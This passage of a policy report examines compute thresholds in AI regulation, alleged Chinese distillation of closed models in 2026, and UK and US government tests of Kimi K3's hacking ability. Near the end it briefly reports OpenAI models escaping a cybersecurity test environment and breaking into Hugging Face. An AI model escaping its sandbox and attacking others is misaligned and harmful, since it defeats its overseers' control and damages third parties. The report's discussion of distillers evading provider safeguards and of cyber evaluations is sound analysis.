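The transformer shows how both findings can be right. It took little compute to invent, but its advantage grows with scale, so a laboratory restricted to eight chips could have built one without learning how valuable it was. Ho also reports the opposite problem, citing an OpenAI researcher who says that many ideas look good in small trials but fail in large ones. Researchers under a strict cap would therefore have no reliable way to tell which of their many ideas were good.

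Such a cap may also matter more in the future. The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. That is more than the November 2026 export rule lets a foreign data center provide to Chinese companies without a license. But researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, and they could still read everything published elsewhere.

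### Lowering the threshold as methods improve

To keep covering models with the same ability, a regulator would have to divide the compute threshold every year by g, the factor by which the compute needed for that ability falls annually. The European Commission can change its threshold, but Ansari notes that it has no formula for doing so automatically.

A formula for lowering the threshold would need a value for g, the factor by which the required compute falls each year, and estimates of g vary too widely to choose one. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP should fall to about 10²⁵ after two years if g is 3, to 10²⁴ if g is 10, and to 3 × 10²² if g is 60. The last figure is below 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

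Lower thresholds also catch more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained 81 models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 with more than 10²⁵. Its high-end forecasts are 148 and 306. On the median figures, cutting the threshold tenfold would roughly double the number of models to examine. There would be fewer developers than models, since the big companies train several each. But the newly covered developers would tend to be smaller, and testing is a heavier burden for them.

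Erben and colleagues instead propose raising the European threshold. Leading developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Raising it makes sense for examining the most capable models, where new abilities are likely to appear first. But lowering it makes sense for keeping control of an ability that regulators already know to be dangerous, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

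Lowering the threshold also eventually stops working. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Monitoring could become impractical well before that. A single server with eight H100s, running for a year at 40% of its top speed, performs about 10²³ FLOP. An ability that initially requires 10²⁶ FLOP comes within reach of that server after 6.3 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, 3 years if it falls tenfold and 1.7 years if it falls sixtyfold. For this reason, Barnett would also restrict research into better algorithms.

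Regulators would also have to find out when an ability needed less compute than before, although nobody is required to test models below the threshold. Adjusting the threshold to keep up with dangerous abilities therefore depends on the kind of testing it was supposed to replace.

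## Training on the outputs of closed models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It saves compute because the teacher's developer has already done the training that produced the abilities being copied. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of distilling closed models on a very large scale without permission. If the accusations are right, Chinese developers have used text from those models to gain some of the abilities that chip controls were meant to keep from China.

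### Two forms of distillation

When a language model predicts the next token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a good teacher might give 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney", and spread the rest over everything else. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. At each position in the text, the training program tries to reduce

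L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

In the other form, the developer collects answers that the teacher has written and fine-tunes the student on them. The student learns only from the token w that the teacher actually wrote, so the formula shrinks to

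L = −log q(w)

This is ordinary training on text written by a model. Each token carries less information, because a single answer of "Canberra" doesn't show that the teacher gave "Sydney" the highest probability of any wrong answer. The second formula gives the same result as the first when averaged over a huge number of answers to the same prompt, but collecting that many would be very wasteful.

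Anyone who has the teacher model's weights can calculate the probability it gives to every possible next token. Users of a closed model get text and at most the probabilities of a few leading tokens, so outsiders have to train on its written answers. Epoch AI points out that calling this distillation stretches the term's original meaning, although nearly everyone now does. Many American developers also hide the reasoning their models write before answering, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. This leaves a student model with less to learn from.

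A developer can also use a closed model without copying its answers. CNAS lists two such uses: filtering errors out of training data and grading the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can grade answers to math problems, but checking the conversion of a large program to another programming language takes a very capable grader.

### How much compute it saves

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several smaller Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had pre-trained. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of math problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of science questions.

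| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student needs much less memory than R1 but nearly as much computation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The 7-billion-parameter student does less than a fifth of R1's computation per token. It scores under five points lower than R1 on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA.

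Epoch AI concludes that the student models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than usual for their GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for their MATH scores. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 written examples, the form of distillation available to outsiders, and not on R1's probabilities, as a footnote in Epoch's article says. But the examples included R1's full reasoning, which a closed provider would probably have hidden, so outsiders distilling a closed model may get worse results.

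The large difference between the two tests suggests that gains on any one benchmark don't reliably predict the overall gain. For broader ability, Epoch AI relies on two weaker comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI has the weights of its teacher models, so it can use the form of distillation that outsiders can't.

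Epoch AI guesses from these comparisons that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability severalfold. Mixture-of-experts designs save about as much, and a developer can use both. No one has measured the effect of distillation properly. According to CNAS, that would require training the same large model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

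### What a student does not get

Smaller students are less capable, and the size of the loss varies by benchmark. The R1 student with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 10 points lower on MATH than the one with 32 billion, 28 points lower on GPQA and 44 points lower on AIME. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. Small models are especially weak at recalling facts, probably because they have fewer parameters to store them in. Developers may also choose distillation data with particular benchmarks in mind, in which case the scores overstate the student's ability on other tasks.

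IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a Washington research institute, notes that a teacher's outputs don't always improve the student, because they can interact unpredictably with what it has already learned. For general reasoning and long tasks with tools, a student usually has to practice by trial and error in reinforcement learning, because its mistakes differ from the teacher's. A closed model can help by grading the student's attempts, but the developer still has to build the practice environments and run the training.

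The teacher's refusals are also unlikely to carry over to the new model, because someone collecting useful answers has no reason to keep them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, although it reports no tests of such models. The teacher's refusals do offer some protection, since a distiller can't directly copy weapon instructions that the teacher doesn't produce. They offer less in cybersecurity, where much of the ability to break into systems comes from ordinary programming skill, which every closed provider sells.

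### The disclosures of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

On February 23, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the accounts to the three companies "with high confidence", partly because some account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

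On June 10, Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. According to a report carried by Euronext, operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities that Anthropic says it targeted |
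|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning in agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning in agents |

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on about 4 billion tokens. Even a third of the lower estimate is over ten times that amount, so lack of data was probably not the main obstacle for these companies.

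In an April memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The memorandum committed the government to sharing information with AI companies and exploring penalties, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios conceded the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. The copies may merely appear comparable on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International.

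By September, the official view was much stronger. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named the four companies that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory gives little evidence for that conclusion, and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which could explain some of the other late entries, but not these two. The agencies may have good intelligence that DeepSeek used American models and still have been careless about which American models' outputs it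 used to train which of its own models.

The most independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages. Reuters also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, although the government documents contain no instruction to distill American models.

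These documents confirm that Chinese researchers and companies train on American models' outputs and describe it openly, but they don't establish the scale of the secret campaigns, because the 10,750 examples in a paper are far fewer than 28.8 million exchanges.

### Interests and replies

Most of the numbers come from companies that gain from the accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that cost billions of dollars to develop, and cheap open-weight rivals threaten those sales. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that the dispute with Alibaba raised the question of whether Anthropic could defend its lead, ahead of a possible public offering. Anthropic has also long campaigned for export controls. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the think tank SCSP, which favors a tough response, calls the exchange counts allegations that nobody has independently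 verified.

The figures could be accurate despite the commercial motive, since Anthropic can see its own traffic and would take a serious risk by naming companies wrongly. It is much less able to judge how much the outputs helped the accused companies, because only those companies know how they used them.

Those companies have said little. Chinese officials said more at a July meeting with the US Commerce Department, where they defended distillation as a standard technique. According to AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In September, after the American agencies' advisory, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

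The most detailed Chinese critique, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accuses the American companies of a double standard. Two early American models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, were also trained on outputs of OpenAI's models, and nobody called that a national security threat. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The article's other example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, which turned out to be a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is a poor comparison, because Moonshot had published the weights for others to build on.

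The charge of hypocrisy matters for deciding who has been wronged, but abilities would spread just as easily if every provider had given permission.

The critique's more relevant argument is that distillation can't supply an efficient model design, and that DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and its version of mixture of experts were real inventions that American developers could study. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several factors.

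The timing only partly supports the official's account. SCSP reads the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks as about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025. The gap grew to about 9 by November 2025, then narrowed again in 2026. Most of the campaigns that the American agencies describe began in 2025 or later, after the largest narrowing. Earlier campaigns may have gone undetected, and the 2026 narrowing fits the official's account better. But a severalfold saving is not enough to explain how developers with a tenth of the compute stayed so close.

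### Does distillation weaken chip controls?

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that distillation undercuts chip controls. The controls are meant to preserve an American advantage in computing power, but a Chinese developer that can't buy the chips can still get part of what they produced by training on American models' answers. CNAS adds that generating data on American servers frees the developer's own chips for other work. It also noted that in June 2026 the Commerce Department did not count access to a hosted model as an item that export rules could control.

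Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion. It says much of the progress of Chinese companies came from American models, and that people are wrong to take this progress as evidence that the controls have failed. It also argues that distilling "at scale requires access to advanced chips", so restricting chips limits distillation as well as direct training.

The second claim combines two steps that take very different amounts of compute: collecting the outputs and training on them. The developer can collect the outputs with ordinary computers, because the provider's chips generate the text. 400 billion tokens of text take up less than two terabytes, which fits on a hard drive.

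Training on the text does need AI chips, though not many. A single pass through 400 billion tokens with 37 billion active parameters takes

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 9 × 10²² FLOP

or less than 3% of V3's pre-training. A data center at the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule would finish in three and a half days at 40% utilization. For one pass through the 4 billion tokens of R1 examples with a 32-billion-parameter student, a single server with eight H100s would need about three days.

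Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the work. The student must already be a strong model before it can learn much from a frontier teacher, and pre-training one takes far more compute than the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers also need chips. CNAS makes this case for keeping the controls, and a company that hopes to compete with Anthropic needs compute for all of this work. But a developer with smaller ambitions can skip pre-training, which takes the most compute, by starting from published weights, as the Shanghai researchers did with Qwen.

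The two conclusions are partly compatible. If distillation makes each training operation three times as effective, a developer with half as many chips as a rival still gets half as much effective compute. The controls therefore keep their relative effect, and the country with more chips stays ahead. In that sense, Anthropic is right that distillation is no argument for giving up the controls.

However, distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to five, the 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the remote-access rule allows in 90 days is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without distillation, which is close to or above the European threshold. Most legal counts of training compute would not reflect this difference because they leave out the teacher model's compute.

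Distillation makes chip controls less effective at preventing others from gaining a particular dangerous ability, even if the controls still help a country or company stay ahead. To replace safety evaluation before release, the controls would have to prevent others from gaining that ability.

### Safeguards at the closed providers

If chip controls don't stop distillation, the providers of closed models have to stop it themselves. Anthropic trains classifiers to detect traffic that looks like data collection, checks some kinds of customers more strictly, and shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba in June, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The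 spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

By late 2026 these measures seemed to be having some effect. In the Reuters report carried by The Business Times, the person who partly blamed them for Z.ai's delay called them "increasingly effective". This account is more informative than the exchange counts, because a developer that didn't depend on American outputs would not have slowed down when it lost them. Still, it comes from one anonymous person, and the company may prefer to blame a rival's safeguards for its own engineering problems.

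The safeguards also pushed developers to distill other providers' models. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin. Providers' safeguards are therefore only as effective as those of the least careful provider with a strong model. Providers also disagree on whom to serve. Google allows customers in Hong Kong and Singapore as long as they don't distill, and OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere.

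OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they would share, at least in the spring. CNAS recommends official guidance on the antitrust question, since no single company or agency has enough information and authority to stop distillation.

The American agencies also suggest that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This could ruin a distiller's training data without alerting them. But a legitimate customer suspected by mistake could also get wrong answers, and might not notice them when using the model for medical research or security work. If the provider refused to answer instead, that customer would at least know to complain.

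None of these safeguards works once a developer has published the student model. Other developers can then use it as a teacher without a provider monitoring them. They can also train their models to match its full output probabilities, which they could never do with the closed original. CNAS and Just Security both expect abilities to spread through the Chinese AI industry this way.

### Withholding the strongest models

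A provider can prevent distillation more reliably by withholding its best model from the public or offering it only to selected customers. Epoch AI lists this among the main limits on how far developers with little compute can keep up.

The erosion formula gives a rough estimate of how much time preventing distillation would gain. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of s, losing it delays a developer with a fixed amount of compute by log(s) ÷ log(g) years, where g is again the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If s is three to five, the delay is about 12 to 18 months when g is 3, six to eight months when g is 10, and three to five months when g is 60. The shortest delay is the least likely, because the sixtyfold estimate includes distilled models and would be lower without them. The real delay would probably be shorter than the formula suggests, though,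 because most developers' compute is growing and they could keep learning from older public models.

Even a six-month delay would be about as long as the current lag on cyber tasks. A release gate could cause this delay as a side effect, because outside developers can't train on the outputs of a closed model that is held back for failing its tests. Chip controls can't do this, since they leave American companies free to sell access to whatever they train. The gate would have to cover every provider with a comparable model, or distillers would switch to a provider it didn't cover.

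When a model is withheld, the provider loses revenue that would help pay for its next model, and network defenders outside the selected group lose a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers do. Giving defenders early access, as the June 2026 executive order envisages, reduces the loss to defenders, but every additional customer is another possible source of outputs for training other models.

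## Kimi K3, an open model close behind the frontier

A year and a half after R1, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model. Customers could use it through Moonshot's service from July 16, 2026, and anyone could download the weights from July 27. Between those dates, British and American government testers measured how well K3 could hack and published the results, but they had no power to delay the release.

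### Eleven days as a closed model

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights by July 27. It also admitted that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Until the weights came out, K3 was in effect a closed model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the time to test Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before anyone could download the model, so network defenders had some notice of what it could do. Four days is too little time to patch much, but DeepSeek's users had no such notice before R1.

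The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited the testers, who ran only a selection of their cyber tests. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), AISI planned to measure K3's lag behind closed models only after the weights were public. If a developer doesn't share its weights with testers early, the most thorough tests happen after release, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

Only Moonshot and the Chinese authorities could have acted on the results, because AISI and CAISI have no authority over a company in Beijing. The city's government was promoting the model, and on July 18 it published a notice titled *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Even if the testers had reported that K3 broke into every network they gave it, Moonshot could still have released the weights on schedule.

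### The design, and an estimate of its training compute

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, or under 4%, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token.

About three-quarters of K3's attention layers also use a more efficient method. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that the more efficient layers keep a running summary of fixed size, so their work only doubles.

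The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) credits these changes and better training data with a 2.5-fold improvement in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2. If so, K3's methods need about 40% as much compute as K2's to reach the same performance. K2 came out in July 2025, so this is one company's progress over one year. The figure is close to the 2.7-fold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training, but Moonshot measured it on its own models and has an interest in reporting a large improvement.

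Neither the launch post nor Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives the number of training tokens. The standard estimate still shows how many tokens it would take to reach the legal thresholds. With 104 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens takes

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Moonshot trained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3 used.

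| Tokens used to pre-train K3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below the EU threshold |
| 16 trillion | 10²⁵ | At the EU threshold |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Above it |
| 160 trillion | 10²⁶ | At the California and New York threshold |

K3 probably passed the European threshold, because developers seldom train a larger model on less text than its predecessor, and reinforcement learning also counts toward the European total. K3 almost certainly stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, since reaching that would have required ten times as many tokens as K2 used. So K3, the strongest open-weight model of its day, would not have been a "frontier model" under the California and New York laws.

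If K3 did pass the European threshold, the weights still came out six days before the Commission could enforce the duties that follow.

K3's size makes it hard to run. At four bits per parameter, the weights are about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more linked chips. That recommendation is for companies serving many customers efficiently, and Dell lists one of its servers, with Nvidia B300 chips, as compatible. Most individuals couldn't run K3, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

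### What the British and American testers found

The first of the two tests, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The early milestones include crashing V8, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

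The second is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

K3 was compared with the leading American models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

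| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

K3 was thus a clear advance on earlier open models but still far behind the closed ones. It never took over the browser engine, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best American models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

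K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, somebody who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real attack, failed attempts can set off alarms, which the simulation left out. The simulated network also had no active defenders and contained a deliberately planted way in.

K3's safeguards didn't interfere with either test, but the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers face. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities, which is the right comparison for tracking progress. It overstates the American models' lead for an attacker without special access, who may get more help from a model that scores 32% than from one that scores 76% but refuses.

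### Weeks behind or months behind

K3 looked much closer to the frontier on general tests. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, second on Vals AI's and first on a ranking of models for building web pages. The scores in Moonshot's model card were close.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
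| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

Judged by the rankings, K3 was weeks, or at most a few months, behind the frontier, since hardly any closed model ranked above it. Cyber tests give longer estimates. Clark reports that shortly before testing K3, AISI compared models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier. AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, though the lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks. The joint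 evaluation did not include an estimate of K3's lag, but The Decoder thinks the evaluation's results fit AISI's range.

All these estimates start from the closed model's release date, so they leave out the time the company had the model before release. In July 2026 OpenAI was already testing a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders who get early access to such models have longer than the published lag before an open model catches up.

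One possible reason the lag depends so much on the test is that some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.2 scored 91.2 on GPQA Diamond, within three points of GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did far worse at hacking. The gaps are wider on Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, where scores are lower and better models still have room to score higher.

Long chains of steps also magnify small differences in how reliably models complete each step. If every step of the simulated attack were equally hard, a model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time would complete all 32 steps about 10% of the time (0.93³² ≈ 0.10), while one that succeeds 98.5% of the time would complete them about 62% of the time. Those completion rates are close to the results for K3 and the best American models, respectively. Real steps vary in difficulty, but modest differences in reliability still compound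 over the whole attack.

The general tests also put the closed models at a disadvantage, because Moonshot's comparisons left their safeguards on. Claude Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which apparently means the service passed the work to a weaker model. Moonshot says this may have lowered Fable's score. On Moonshot's own coding test, which includes some security work, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards stopped it on 10 of 80 tasks.

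Another explanation, suggested by The Decoder, is that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's outputs. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so those outputs would teach a model general coding but little about attacks. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because K3's math skills also lag far behind the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and providers don't block math requests.

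A regulator who relied on general indexes would have overestimated how dangerous K3 was as a hacker, and training compute would have been even less informative. In a week of trying the model, the testers found that it could write software almost as well as the best closed models but couldn't finish a single browser exploit. A regulator couldn't have inferred that from a training-compute figure of around 10²⁵ FLOP.

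### The chips, and the accusation of distillation

Moonshot's launch post doesn't name the chips used for training. It says Moonshot ran some of the benchmarks on Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for China, and Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports tests on Nvidia's H200 and on other companies' chips. Both Nvidia chips could legally reach China at some point before July 2026, but a company may train a model on quite different hardware from what it uses for testing.

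At 40% utilization, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,300 H100s or 22,000 H20s. Neither number is implausible for a leading Chinese developer. The Information's report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3 makes fewer, faster chips more likely.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300s, which are newer than any of these and subject to export controls. But Chinese companies could legally rent such chips abroad until November 2026, so Moonshot could have used GB300s without anyone breaking the rules. If Moonshot rented them, K3 is evidence of what the rental loophole allowed. If smugglers supplied them, K3 is evidence of poor enforcement. If Moonshot used only H20s, then even the chips that Washington chose to allow were enough to train K3.

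Moonshot was short of computing power. It had to pause new subscriptions after the launch, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. But such a shortage doesn't prevent a developer from publishing weights, and may even encourage the developer to do so, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models", and in particular of training K3 on Claude Fable 5's best outputs. In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of collecting millions of Claude's answers. Uren and The Decoder report Kratsios's accusations but mention no published evidence for them.

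In the technical report released with K3's weights, Moonshot says it used distillation, but from its own models. The company trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined their abilities in a single student. This account doesn't answer the accusation, because the teachers could have been trained on outputs from American models.

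Some well-placed Americans doubt that distillation was decisive. Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who didn't think K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". OpenAI has complained to Congress about Chinese distillation, so his remark carries some weight. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that the effect is shrinking as training methods change. K3's size partly supports them. Even if K3 used no more training data than K2, its pre-training would have taken more than three times as much compute, and distillation didn't supply that compute.

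### Washington and Beijing consider restrictions

Alongside the American accusations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". American companies generally need a license to export controlled goods to a firm on the Entity List. A listing could therefore make it harder for Moonshot to get chips for its next model, but it would do nothing about K3.

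Some people in Washington wanted to go further and ban open-weight models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said the leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other companies published a letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Like the closed-model companies, Nvidia had a financial interest in the outcome, because it sells chips to everyone who runs a model.

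Uren argues against a ban by citing an incident from that same month. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most open-weight models. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyze the attack, but closed models refused because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A ban keeping GLM-5.2 out of the United States would have denied Hugging Face that option.

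A ban would also be hard to make effective. The government could order Hugging Face to remove K3, but the model card also links to ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site. American companies would probably obey a ban, but criminals and users in the rest of the world would not.

China's government has more power over these releases because the developers are under its jurisdiction. It has generally presented AI as a public good for all countries, and openness has helped Chinese companies find users abroad. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in late 2025 that openness was necessary "for people to use our models". But reports in July suggested that Beijing was considering limits on exporting new open-weight models. Uren finds this believable because a government so concerned with control is unlikely to stay comfortable with powerful hacking tools that anyone can download.

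In October, China proposed export controls on some uses of AI in hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that can do these things would be covered.

Unlike the American chip rules, the Chinese draft defines what it restricts by what the technology can do. To apply it to a model like K3, an official would have to test how good the model was at writing malware. If the official could then refuse permission to publish the weights, the result would be a release gate run by the one government able to enforce it on Moonshot.

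### Moonshot removes hacking data from K3.1 Pro

On October 24, Moonshot launched a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking by removing cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding material. According to AsiaOne, the company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

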